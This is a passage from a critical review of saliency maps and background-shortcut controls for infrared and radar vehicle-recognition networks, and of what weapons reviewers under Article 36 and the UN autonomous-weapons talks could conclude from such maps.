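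SIDU had the best overall scores, but it cannot produce a map for a chosen class, and its maps seemed to "focus random areas". Bayer and colleagues considered RISE the clearest method. Grad-CAM's poor scores may come partly from the step that sets negative values to zero. This step often left its maps empty or nearly empty, and an empty map gives no useful order for deleting pixels.

### Hot engines in the DSIAC images

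*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) used night-time infrared images of eight types of military vehicle at distances of 1,000 to 2,000 metres. The images came from videos in the DSIAC dataset, which a US Army laboratory recorded in 2006 with infrared and visible-light cameras. The vehicles drove in rough circles in front of a stationary camera.

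Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so Mital and colleagues tested a small YOLOv8 detector on vehicle orientations that were absent from the real training images. They then added 9,000 synthetic images that included the missing orientations. They made these images from three-dimensional vehicle models in a game engine.

To find out why the detector confused certain vehicles, they computed SHAP maps for patches inside the boxes. An SUV mistaken for a BTR-70 had a bright region on its hot bonnet, in about the same place as the BTR-70's hot exhaust. They therefore made the synthetic SUV's surface less reflective, so that the rest of its body looked more like the real SUV's. The detector also seemed to confuse the hot engine panel of the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, with the exhaust, so they made the synthetic engine unrealistically dark to make the detector rely on it less.

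They retrained the detector after each change. Their accuracy measure, mAP50, averages precision over all classes and counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. They averaged the results over four random seeds.

| Training images | mAP50 (%) |
|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0 |
| Real and original synthetic | 94.6 |
| Real and synthetic, with the SUV changed | 95.7 |
| Real and synthetic, with the ZSU-23-4 changed | 95.7 |
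| Real and synthetic, with both changed | 96.1 |

Most of the gain, 4.6 of the 6.1 points, came before anyone used a saliency map. The changes guided by the maps added 1.5 points and reduced the number of SUVs mistaken for a BTR-70 from 57 to 24.

The gain shows that the changes helped, but not that the maps were faithful. Mital and colleagues did not compare these changes with ones chosen without SHAP. The table of errors already showed which vehicles the detector confused, and an engineer who looked at those images might have noticed the hot spots. Making the synthetic SUV more realistic could also have helped regardless of which areas the map highlighted.

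Two details in the paper add to the doubt. Mital and colleagues attribute the SUV errors to the bonnet and the exhaust in the main text, but in the supplement they name the area around the wheel arch as the most likely cause. When they changed the left side of the ZSU-23-4, errors also fell considerably on the right side. They suggest that the detector had learned subtler features of the whole vehicle. If so, the improvement did not depend only on the region highlighted in the map.

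A more direct test would be to render the same ZSU-23-4 with a hot and a cold engine and check whether the detector's output changes. The engine is part of the vehicle, but its heat depends on how long it has been running. An attribution map centred on a hot engine would therefore pass any test of whether attribution falls on the target, even if the detector failed on a vehicle that had been parked all night.

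With the synthetic images added, the study's detector mistook background for vehicles much less often, and the average SHAP contribution from inside the box rose from 39% to 54%. If these figures are shares of the total, nearly half of the contribution still came from outside the box. Only a region control could show whether the detector needed that background.

### Explanations for operators and for two sensors

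In *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026) combined a larger YOLOv8 detector with SHAP in a system called Digital Shield. They trained it on a public set of 26,315 images in 12 classes, including tanks, artillery, warships and civilian vehicles. It reached an mAP50 of 92.3%, compared with 88.7% for YOLOv5s and 83.4% for Faster R-CNN, but they tuned their own detector and left the other two on default settings. They report a 70/15/15 split between training, validation and testing, but their image counts correspond to about 84%, 11% and 5%.

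These figures measure the detector, not the explanations. Al-Omari and colleagues write that operators could use SHAP to check whether the detector had responded to a truck's chassis or to a shadow in the desert. They did not test this with operators or with a planted shadow, and they leave evaluating trust to future work. In the caption of their one example, an image of aircraft, they mention boxes and confidence scores but no SHAP values.

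Digital Shield computes an explanation only if the object belongs to a high-priority class, the confidence is in an uncertain range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or the operator asks for one. However, a detector that relies on a shortcut can be confident even when it is wrong. If it labelled a military truck "civilian vehicle" with a confidence of 0.95 because of the road beneath the truck, Digital Shield would not compute an explanation unless the operator asked.

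Vakil, Blasch and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data*, asked which of two sensors a network was using. They combined video with signals from radio receivers that do not transmit. The data came from ESCAPE, a US Air Force collection in which similar vehicles try to evade tracking, for example by swapping places in a garage. Their saliency method needed a single image, so they laid a graph of the radio signal over each video frame.

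The network reached an F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, of up to 0.9 out of 1. Vakil and colleagues sorted the maps by hand into those that highlighted the video, the radio graph or both. The video dominated while the vehicle was in view, and the radio signal became more important when the vehicle was hidden. This is plausible, but they call the sorting subjective, and they knew when each vehicle was visible.

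They also made the maps for the training frames. The network could have memorised noise in the radio graph that identified a moment in the recording, and the map would then highlight the graph just as it would if the graph contained useful information about the vehicle. Replacing the graph with one from another moment when the same vehicle was hidden would help to show whether the network had memorised noise or was using information about the vehicle.

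### A toolkit for testing

*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes a freely available toolkit from the American company Kitware that includes occlusion, RISE and D-RISE. The toolkit separates altering the image from turning the changed outputs into a map, so users can combine different versions of each step. All its methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings.

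The paper recommends saliency maps for verification and validation. It gives the hypothetical case of two aircraft detectors that score equally well, although one has learned to recognise shadows. To test whether maps can help in such a case, Hu, Tunison and colleagues compared two detectors on drone photographs. For pedestrians, one detector's maps highlighted the head and feet, while the other's highlighted the torso. Neither detector was known to rely on a shortcut such as shadows, so the comparison could not show whether the maps would have exposed one.

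The paper cites the US Department of Defense's principles for AI, which include traceability and reliability, as a motivation for such tools. Defence testers might want the toolkit for this reason, but the citation is not evidence that they have used it. The toolkit's results also depend on its settings. The paper's sample code for D-RISE uses 500 masks, a tenth of the number that Petsiuk and colleagues used for most of their maps. With the same grid, the random error would be about three times as large.

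### What the detector studies tested

| Study | What it measured | Control for spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Position of the brightest point, deletion and insertion | Planted dot, in everyday photographs |
| Bayer and colleagues | Deletion and insertion in four bands | None |
| Mital and colleagues | Accuracy before and after changes to synthetic vehicles | None |
| Al-Omari and colleagues | Accuracy and speed of the detector | None |
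| Vakil and colleagues | F1 score and hand-sorted maps | None |
| Hu, Tunison and colleagues | Accuracy and example maps of two detectors | None in the comparison of detectors |

There is much less evidence for infrared and visible-light detectors than for radar. Several groups have removed the vehicle or the ground from MSTAR radar images and remeasured accuracy. None of the infrared and visible-light vehicle studies in the table did this, so they cannot show how much their detectors depend on the background.

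Studies of infrared and visible-light target detectors document few shortcuts. The clearest case is the confusion between hot engines and exhausts, although the evidence for its cause comes mainly from the saliency maps. Mital and colleagues warn that the DSIAC videos lack variety and have similar, stationary backgrounds, which makes the collection site a possible shortcut, but they did not test for it. They used only night images taken over a narrow range of distances, so their results do not show whether a detector would rely on time of day or distance.

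The stationary camera would make a region control fairly easy. A moving vehicle uncovers ground that it hid in earlier frames. An experimenter could erase the vehicle with pixels from frames where that ground is visible, then check whether the detector still draws a box. To test the class prediction, the experimenter could paste the vehicle into a video of another vehicle type, recorded at the same distance and time of day.

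### The tank and the weather

The best-known story about a shortcut in target recognition is probably not true. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks among trees. The network classified every test photograph correctly but failed on new ones, because the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and those without in another.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, compares dozens of versions of the story. In some the tanks appear on sunny days, in others on cloudy days, and in one the two rolls of film were developed differently. The versions also differ in the decade, the number of photographs and whether the task was to find tanks or to tell American tanks from Russian ones. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, traces the story to a 1992 paper by Hubert and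 Stuart Dreyfus, which calls it a "legend" and gives no source.

The tank-detector story probably began with a question at a conference. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. The speaker described a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin objected that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he does not mention anyone checking this.

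The essay suggests that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their image processing removed differences in overall brightness, so the network may have been unable to make the mistake in the story. The AI Incident Database's *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* lists the story as an incident, although one of the reports attached to the entry is the same essay that calls the story a legend.

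The essay argues that modern networks are unlikely to make this mistake, partly because developers usually vary the brightness of training images, and partly because a heatmap would reveal it. It cites a 2017 demonstration in which covering the sky in a picture of a tank did not affect a photograph classifier, but covering the tank's treads did. This is reasonable evidence about one network and one picture, but it does not show that a heatmap would expose a network that had learned to recognize the weather, since most of the maps in Clark and colleagues' brightness experiment mainly reflected the brightness of the picture.

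## Networks retrained to ignore the background

The most direct way to stop a network from relying on clutter is to record the same vehicles on many kinds of ground. Radar flights are expensive, so researchers have mostly changed the training method instead. They then have to show that the network no longer relies on clutter, and some have used attribution both to train the network and to check the result.

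### Masks in the image and inside the network

The simplest technique is a target mask, which blacks out everything except the vehicle before the image chip reaches the network. A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector can draw the mask automatically by keeping pixels that are much brighter than their surroundings.

In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), the group that also measured clutter shares in eight MSTAR networks, tried CFAR masks on two existing networks. They trained the networks on three types of vehicle in one grass field and tested them on the same types in two other fields. The masks raised accuracy in the new fields from 69.1% to 85.3% for A-ConvNet and from 76.9% to 83.4% for ECCNet, which has an attention module. On the ordinary ten-class test, however, the masks lowered accuracy by 3.2 and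 2.1 points, respectively. A CFAR mask removes the shadow along with the clutter, and the shadow can show useful details such as the gun barrel of a T-72.

HDANet, the group's own network, computes a soft mask internally. It multiplies its feature maps by a mask value at each position, so a value near 0 suppresses that position and a value near 1 keeps it. Training minimises

L = L_class + L_align + 0.1 × L_seg + 0.01 × L_sparse

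L_class is the classification error. L_align compares the features of two altered copies of each chip, with slight rotation or noise, and is small if they agree. L_seg is small if the network can reproduce a rough outline of the target. L_sparse is the average mask value, which pushes the mask towards zero except where the other terms keep it higher. The outlines come from saliency maps, which Li and colleagues made by applying a variant of Grad-CAM to an already trained VGG16 network, using SmoothGrad to average out bright points in the clutter.

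HDANet scored 99.6% on the ordinary test, so its mask did not reduce accuracy as the CFAR masks did. The table compares it with five other networks, none of which used a CFAR mask. The clutter share is the portion of the Shapley values attributed to clutter, measured on the training chips.

| Network | Clutter share (%) | Accuracy in new fields (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HDANet | 15.4 | 94.8 |
| SNINet | 26.0 | 67.0 |
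| A-ConvNet | 27.7 | 69.1 |
| TDDA | 34.5 | 73.1 |
| ECCNet | 46.7 | 76.9 |
| MVGGNet | 55.7 | 73.5 |

HDANet had the smallest clutter share and the highest accuracy in the new fields. Among the other five networks, though, those with larger clutter shares were mostly more accurate there (rank correlation +0.9), and the one with the smallest share was the least accurate. The networks also differ in design and in how tightly they crop the chip, and these differences may affect accuracy more than clutter share does.

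The mask also accounts for only part of HDANet's accuracy. Li and colleagues built the network up in steps and tested each version in the new fields. The basic version, with no mask and no altered copies, scored 86.6%, almost 10 points above ECCNet. Adding altered copies raised accuracy to 87.1%, the mask then raised it to 92.3%, and the alignment term to 94.8%. They did not report the clutter share at each step, so it is unclear whether the mask or something else reduced it. The test was also fairly narrow, with three classes, all on grass.

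### Training on exchanged backgrounds

Contrastive training teaches a network which images should have similar internal representations. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to represent them similarly and to represent other images differently. Both copies of a radar chip show the same vehicle on the same ground, so the network can match them by the ground.

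Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR*, added comparisons in which the ground is no help. They cut vehicles out with a CFAR detector and pasted them onto ground from other classes. A matching pair then shows one vehicle on two different grounds, and a non-matching pair shows two vehicles on the same ground. With s⁺ as the similarity of a matching pair and s⁻ as that of each non-matching pair, the loss is

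L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant. Suppose that τ is 0.5 and there is one non-matching pair. A network that describes only the ground gives s⁺ = 0 and s⁻ = 1, for a loss of 2.13. A network that describes only the vehicle gives s⁺ = 1 and s⁻ = 0, for a loss of 0.13. In ordinary SimCLR, both networks would have a loss of 0.13 whenever the non-matching chip had a different vehicle on different ground, so training would have no reason to prefer the vehicle.

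The BDDCL method hardly changed accuracy on the ordinary MSTAR test (96.24%, against 96.16% for SimCLR), but the background's Shapley share fell from 35.3% to 16.0%. This drop overstates how much the background's influence declined. The background's Shapley value fell from 0.175 to 0.113, while the target's rose from 0.321 to 0.593. If the target's value had not changed, the background's share would have fallen only to 26.0%. Roughly half of the drop therefore came from a stronger response to the target, assuming that the two networks' scores are on the same scale.

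Zhang and colleagues also replaced the ground in the test chips with ground from randomly chosen classes. BDDCL scored 94.35% on these chips and SimCLR 54.36%. The comparison favours BDDCL because only BDDCL had trained on chips with pasted backgrounds. Seams around the vehicles may therefore have caused some of SimCLR's errors. All the ground came from MSTAR, and Zhang and colleagues did not test either network on vehicles recorded somewhere new.

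BDDCL's average accuracy obscures a weakness on one class, the BRDM-2, where accuracy fell from 97.4% to 82.8% when the ground changed. The network labelled about half of the misclassified chips as the 2S1. Randomly chosen ground would be unlikely to produce so many errors of the same kind, so the cutting or pasting may have damaged some detail that distinguishes the two vehicles.

### Separate slots for target and background

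Another approach, feature disentanglement, stores information about the target and the background separately so that the classifier can receive only the target's part. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) does this with a network called FDSANet.

FDSANet divides the information from each position in the image among four slots, which are lists of numbers. The slots' weights at each position add up to one, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. In the first stage of training, the network turns each slot back into an image, and the sum of the four images has to match the chip with everything except the target blacked out. In the second stage, a classifier learns from the slots that seem to represent the target.

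The software chooses these slots with class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. It keeps a slot if its map is active in the central 9% of the chip and relatively inactive elsewhere. On a 128 × 128 pixel chip, that area is about 38 pixels across, roughly the length of an MSTAR vehicle.

The target received 99.2% of the Shapley credit in FDSANet. When random noise replaced the ground in the test chips, FDSANet's accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 92.0%, while MVGGNet's fell from 99.3% to 8.2%. Because 8.2% is below the 10% expected from guessing, the noise may simply have disrupted MVGGNet, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much the network had relied on the ground.

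FDSANet is more usefully compared with a network based on causal inference, which also aims to remove background bias. The target's share in that network was 99.0%, almost the same as in FDSANet, but its accuracy on the noisy backgrounds was 65.8%, about 26 points lower. A target share close to 100% therefore does not guarantee that a network will remain accurate when the background changes.

The noise test is also artificial, because independent random pixels lack the texture of real ground and replacing everything outside the target mask removes the shadow too. The paper leaves simulating real clutter to future work. The 92.0% may be slightly optimistic, because the four slots were chosen by comparing different numbers of slots on altered backgrounds. On the original chips, FDSANet was more than 5 points less accurate than MVGGNet, so a developer would have to decide whether the protection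 was worth that loss.

### Saliency as training signal and as evidence

Li and colleagues trained HDANet on outlines derived from saliency maps, then presented saliency maps that were more concentrated on the vehicle than those of the other networks. These maps are weaker evidence than they would be for a network trained without saliency, because training had already rewarded HDANet for separating the highlighted region from the rest of the image. Its maps would probably centre on the vehicle even if it still relied on the background.

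FDSANet has a similar problem. Its software selects slots whose activation maps centre on the middle of the chip, and the paper then presents activation maps as evidence that the network separates target from background. The selection itself ensures that the map of any chosen slot looks reasonably well centred.

The network could still use the background despite such a map, because each position in a feature map also contains information from the pixels around it. Suppose the feature at the vehicle's position is v + 0.3g, where v comes from the vehicle and g from the ground beside it. A mask that is 1 at the vehicle and 0 at the ground leaves this feature unchanged. A map made from the masked features would highlight only the vehicle, but the class score would still change with the ground. FDSANet could leak in another way, since the competition between slots shrinks small weights but never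 to zero. The paper acknowledges that target information can leak between slots and adds a second mask to suppress this leakage. Neither paper measured how much information about the ground reaches the classifier through these routes.

The best reply to this objection is a measure that played no part in training. Li and colleagues call their saliency maps qualitative, and they also report Shapley values and accuracy in new fields. HDANet's training did not optimise the Shapley values, and the accuracy test uses real recordings and does not depend on a map. The evidence for HDANet is therefore stronger than the evidence for BDDCL or FDSANet, whose altered chips were composites.

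Even so, neither check establishes how much HDANet still uses the ground. Li and colleagues divided each chip into target and clutter with CFAR, which counts the shadow as clutter. HDANet's mask keeps some edges of the shadow, so part of the 15.4% attributed to clutter may reflect legitimate use of the shadow. Accuracy in new fields can also improve for reasons unrelated to clutter, such as better tolerance of small changes in the vehicle's echoes. Swapping the ground between classes would measure HDANet's remaining use of it more directly.

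BDDCL trains its network on images with exchanged backgrounds, so the network's accuracy on such images partly measures how well it learned the training task. The Shapley values are a more independent check here because they are computed by blacking out regions of the image instead of pasting in new backgrounds.

### Explanations that are part of the computation

Some networks have components that also serve as explanations, such as the learned weights of an attention module like CBAM. Unlike a saliency map made afterwards, these weights take part in the computation, so they show which positions the module strengthens, though not what later layers do with those positions.

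Researchers disagree about whether CBAM reduces reliance on the background in MSTAR chips. In *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Grad-CAM maps suggested that, of the attention modules tested, CBAM relied least on the background. Li and colleagues found that CBAM's own weights were higher on the clutter than on the vehicle in some chips. ECCNet, which contains CBAM, also had a clutter share of 46.7%. But ECCNet was also trained to reconstruct the whole chip, which encouraged it to retain clutter, so CBAM may not be the cause.

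CBAM learns whatever weights reduce the classification error, with no built-in bias toward vehicles, and on MSTAR the clutter helps reduce that error. Its weights come from the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which equals 0.5 when z is 0, so a region with no evidence either way still passes at half strength. HDANet instead uses max(0, tanh z), which is 0 when z is 0.

When the attention study added slight noise to every pixel, the network scored 96.6% with CBAM and 95.3% without it. Better resistance to noise is useful, but a network can have it and still identify targets by the field around them. The study did not measure clutter shares or accuracy on new ground.

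*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* builds its explanation from scattering centres, simple shapes whose radar echoes can be predicted from physics. Two numbers identify the shape: α, which describes how the echo's strength changes with frequency, and the length L. For example, when α = 1, L = 0 indicates a corner where three plates meet, and L above 0 indicates a long corner between two plates.

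The software fits scattering centres to each chip and groups them into components, usually six. Training then makes the network's features split into parts that match these components, and a single layer computes

class score = Σ λᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the strength of component i and λᵢ is its weight. In a simplified case with two components, suppose that the two-plate corners have a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.6, and the cylinders have a strength of 1 and a weight of 0.3. The score is 1.5, of which the corners contribute exactly 1.2. At this last step, the explanation is tied to the computation much more closely than a Grad-CAM map is, because the contributions are the terms that the network adds up.

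The steps before it are less transparent. An ordinary deep network produces the features, and the label "two-plate corner" is accurate only if that component really depends on such corners. The method removes one component at a time, so that Wᵢ − Wᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is component i. Adding these equations for six components gives

W₁ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P₆ + W₇

W₇ is the remainder that matches no component. The classifier also receives it, and it could contain information about the ground. The paper plots the weights of the named components for each class, but not the weight of the remainder.

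As evidence of interpretability, the paper reports that the first stage of the decomposition had errors below 0.015, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing the scale of the features. It also reports that component images from vehicles of the same class were very similar, with an SSIM typically above 0.92. However, SSIM tends to be high for any two images that are mostly black, as these are. The weights also varied between classes, but this would be true of any working classifier.

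Accuracy on MSTAR reached 99.96% with 220 training chips per class, but the training and test chips came from the usual collection, where the background clutter matches between the two sets. The paper doesn't report a clutter share or a test on different ground. A bright point in the grass could also be fitted as a scattering centre, so a component with a clear physical meaning may not belong to the vehicle.

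The physical model would allow a stricter test. An experimenter could compute the echo of one corner on the vehicle, subtract it from the chip, and check whether the matching component and the class score fall by the amount calculated from the weights. Replacing the ground should then leave the vehicle's components almost unchanged.

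## What a weapons reviewer could conclude from a map

Suppose a reviewer has to advise whether the armed forces should use a radar classifier, and where. The classifier has 99% test accuracy, and its saliency maps are all centred on the vehicles. If the classifier had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle, it could still score 99% on test chips from the same collection, and its maps might look much the same.

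### What the official texts require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state chooses its own review method. The answer can be conditional, so a reviewer could accept a classifier for open grassland and reject it for towns.

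The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, to give confidence that they will work as expected against opponents who adapt. Neither the Protocol nor the directive mentions saliency maps.

Countries have also been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for testing with realistic simulations and for measures against biased data sets and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It did not use the words "explainable" or "traceable".

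Both words were in the draft that delegations debated at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, the Russian delegate objects that such concepts are unclear. The Pakistani delegate replies that without them nobody could investigate an attack effectively or establish who was accountable.

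In another United Nations transcript, the British delegate explained that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. She suggested keeping only "explainable" because the two ideas are closely related. But a reviewer looking for shortcuts may learn more from the origin of the data than from an explanation of one output, since many shortcuts come from how the images were collected.

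The Chilean delegate complained in a third United Nations transcript that the next draft kept "traceable" but dropped explainability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the adopted report includes neither. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The group's chair, presenting the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, said its measures against risk still depend on being able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

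The report is not binding. On 21 November 2026 the Convention's review conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The wording on explainability could therefore change again.

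Whether a recognition network would need its own legal review is also unsettled. The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this description could extend Article 36 reviews to equipment that only feeds data to a weapon, though he finds it unclear whether states intended that.

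### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose a map highlights a patch of ground in front of a T-72. The most modest claim is that the patch affected the network's answer for this chip. A reviewer can test this by replacing the patch with ground from another vehicle's chips and, as a control, with ground from other T-72 chips. If neither replacement lowers the T-72 score, the rest of the background may still be enough to produce the answer, so the reviewer also needs to test replacing the whole background.

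To show that the network uses the ground in general, the reviewer has to count how often replacing the ground changes the answer across many chips. The reviewer has to draw these chips at random, because a developer may have picked the supplied ones for their neat maps. If replacing the ground changes the answer for 30 of 100 chips, the true rate probably lies between 22% and 40%. Near-duplicates among the chips would widen that range. The reviewer also has to count each class separately, since Belloni and colleagues' network depended on clutter for the BTR-70 and hardly at all for the ZSU.

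On-target maps are weakest as evidence that the network uses no spurious cue, though people are tempted to use them that way. No number of these maps could prove that claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. Swapping the whole background gives better evidence because it covers every cue in those pixels, including cues that nobody has thought of. If the network's answer stays the same on each of 300 independent chips, the rate of changed answers is probably below 1%, at least for the kinds of ground used in the swap. Even then, the network could be using a hatch that happened to be open on every T-72, or blur left by resizing the image. Both cues would still be present on the vehicle after the swap, and both could produce a map centred on it.

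The claim that the system will work in a new place needs separate evidence. A network can fail there even without a background shortcut. Shaya's network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes even when it saw only the vehicle square. Nor does a shortcut guarantee failure, since the same vehicles may happen to stand on the same kinds of ground in the new place. The only way to settle the claim is to measure accuracy for each class on images from that place. Of the four claims, this one is the closest to what Article 36 requires a state to find out, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the weapon does where it is used.

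### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose there are 200 networks, all with 99% test accuracy. Half rely on a shortcut and are faulty, and the other half are sound. If a reviewer receives one at random, it has a 50% chance of being faulty. Knowing its accuracy does not change that chance, because every network has the same accuracy.

Now suppose that 90% of the sound networks and 60% of the faulty ones produce on-target maps. The chance that a network with on-target maps is faulty is

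(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

Suppose also that 90% of the sound networks and 10% of the faulty ones pass a background swap, meaning that their answers stay the same when the background changes. The table gives the chance that a network relies on a shortcut, given each possible result. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Result | Sound networks with this result, out of 100 | Faulty networks with this result, out of 100 | Chance of a shortcut |
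|---|---|---|---|
| Maps on the target | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| Maps off the target | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Swap passed | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Swap failed | 10 | 90 | 90% |

An on-target map lowers the chance only from 50% to 40%, whereas a passed swap lowers it to 10%. An off-target map is more informative than an on-target one, raising the chance to 80%. With these numbers, a reviewer who sees an off-target map has fairly good reason to investigate, but an on-target map gives little reason to end an investigation.

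Asking for more maps does not necessarily help, because maps of one network tend to share their errors. If every network, sound or faulty, produces either ten on-target maps or none, the chance of a shortcut is still 40% after ten on-target maps. A reviewer who treated the ten maps as independent results would wrongly calculate that it had fallen to 1.7%.

Maps also do not always add information once a network has passed the swap. The ten faulty networks that pass might all rely on a cue on the vehicle itself, and all ten could then have on-target maps. If 90% of the 90 sound networks that pass still have on-target maps, that is another 81. The chance that a network with both a passed swap and an on-target map relies on a shortcut would then be 10/91, or 11%, slightly higher than after the swap alone.

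The conclusion also depends on the reviewer's starting estimate. If the collection records show that each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, a reviewer might start with an 80% chance that the network relies on the background. Maps that highlight the target would lower that only to 73%. Passing a background-swap test would lower it to 31%, which is still too high to approve a weapon.

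Real rates could be better or worse than these. If faulty networks produced on-target maps as often as sound ones, the maps would leave the chance at 50%. To measure the rates, experimenters would need a large set of radar networks that they knew to be sound or faulty. Cardozo and colleagues built a comparable set using simple shapes, training 200 networks for each planted cue.

### An order for the review

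The collection records are the best place to begin. They may show where each vehicle stood, when the radar recorded it, in what weather and with what settings, and how software later cropped or resized the image. The reviewer can list these conditions for each vehicle class without running the network. Any condition that occurs with only a few classes could be a shortcut. On ATRNet-STAR, for instance, the list would show that most vehicle models never appear on bare soil.

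The reviewer can then use maps, mainly to find candidates that the records did not suggest. The reviewer should fix the settings beforehand, use more than one method, and look at class averages as well as single chips, with special attention to chips the network got wrong. Each candidate should then be restated as a prediction that could fail, such as "this network will label a T-72 as a BTR-70 if the ground around it is replaced with ground from the BTR-70 chips".

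Region controls can test that prediction, preferably on chips other than those whose maps suggested it. Reusing the same chips may only confirm a coincidence specific to them. Testing more cues also raises the chance of a false positive. If a reviewer tests 20 harmless cues, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64% when the tests are independent.

In a background swap, the vehicle should keep its shadow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 34 of 100 answers change when the new ground comes from other vehicles' chips, and 4 change when it comes from the same vehicle's chips. Of the 34 changes, about 4 are then due to the editing itself and about 30 to the ground's connection with a class. The reviewer should decide before the test how many changes are acceptable, because a number is easy to excuse afterwards.

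If the network passes, it still needs testing on new scenes with different examples of each vehicle, and with civilian vehicles outside the network's classes. Neither a map nor a background swap on the usual chips would show how confidently the network labels a bus as one of its classes.

Simulations are a weaker substitute for new recordings. At the September session, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the text to specify "realistic" simulations, but the chair said it was unclear what would count as realistic. In radar, for example, simulated ground has only the texture its designers gave it, so a network that depends on the texture of real grass may behave quite differently in simulation. The chair also explained that the wording on simulations was meant to prevent a battleground from becoming a testing ground, a concern that a radar flight over parked vehicles does not raise.

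A reviewer has reason to repeat the controls after retraining, even if accuracy stays the same, because the new version may rely on different cues. The December 2025 draft called for a new review of any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies targets.

### What a reviewer loses without access

| Not available | What the reviewer can no longer do | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
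| Weights | Make gradient or Grad-CAM maps, or randomise the network | Occlusion, RISE, LIME and background swaps |
| Class scores | See a change too small to alter the answer | Count changed answers |
| Training data and collection records | Compare conditions between classes, or retrain on one region | Swap ground between test chips |
| Fresh imagery | Measure accuracy in a new place, or find a cue that every existing image shares | Tests within the original collection |
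| A working copy of the program | Run any test on the network | Read the developer's own results |

A reviewer can run a background swap without the weights, because the test needs only the network's answers. The records are harder to do without. Even if the training images are secret, a list of where each vehicle stood and on what date would let a reviewer form most of the same hypotheses. The reviewer also needs some ground from the original field, because swapping in unfamiliar ground can show that accuracy falls, but not that ground from the BTR-70 chips shifts the answer towards "BTR-70".

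The Geneva talks are unlikely to provide this access. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate stated for the record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data sets. The December 2025 draft only encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial limits. A state that buys a classifier can still make access a condition of the purchase, but it would have to do so before signing, while the supplier still has a reason to agree.

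### The dispute over maps as evidence

Those who favour maps in reviews include Hu, Tunison and colleagues, who recommend them for verification and validation, and Al-Omari and colleagues, who expect operators to use them. The best argument on their side begins with cost. A gradient map takes only a little more computing than the classification itself, while a new radar collection takes aircraft, vehicles and a field. (Methods that run the network thousands of times, such as D-RISE, are slower but still far cheaper than a flight.)

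Maps can also suggest faults that nobody had foreseen. In the COVID-19 radiographs, they led DeGrave and colleagues to notice particular side markers, which someone listing possible faults in advance might have missed.

A map can also be made when there is only one failure to study. Suppose that during a trial the classifier labels a civilian lorry as a ZSU. The network's overall accuracy doesn't explain that error, and there may be no second recording of the lorry. Investigators can start with a map of the one chip, then replace the highlighted region and run the network again. They would need the stored image and the exact version of the network, which is close to what the British delegate meant by traceability.

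Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues make the main case against relying on these maps, based partly on their 2022 user study, in which SmoothGrad maps did not lead participants to reject a faulty network. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues supports similar doubts about complete and linear methods such as SHAP. Radar images give another reason for doubt, because a map can highlight a bright vehicle in the middle of the image chip whatever the network has learned. Someone can also deliberately alter a network so that its maps look reassuring.

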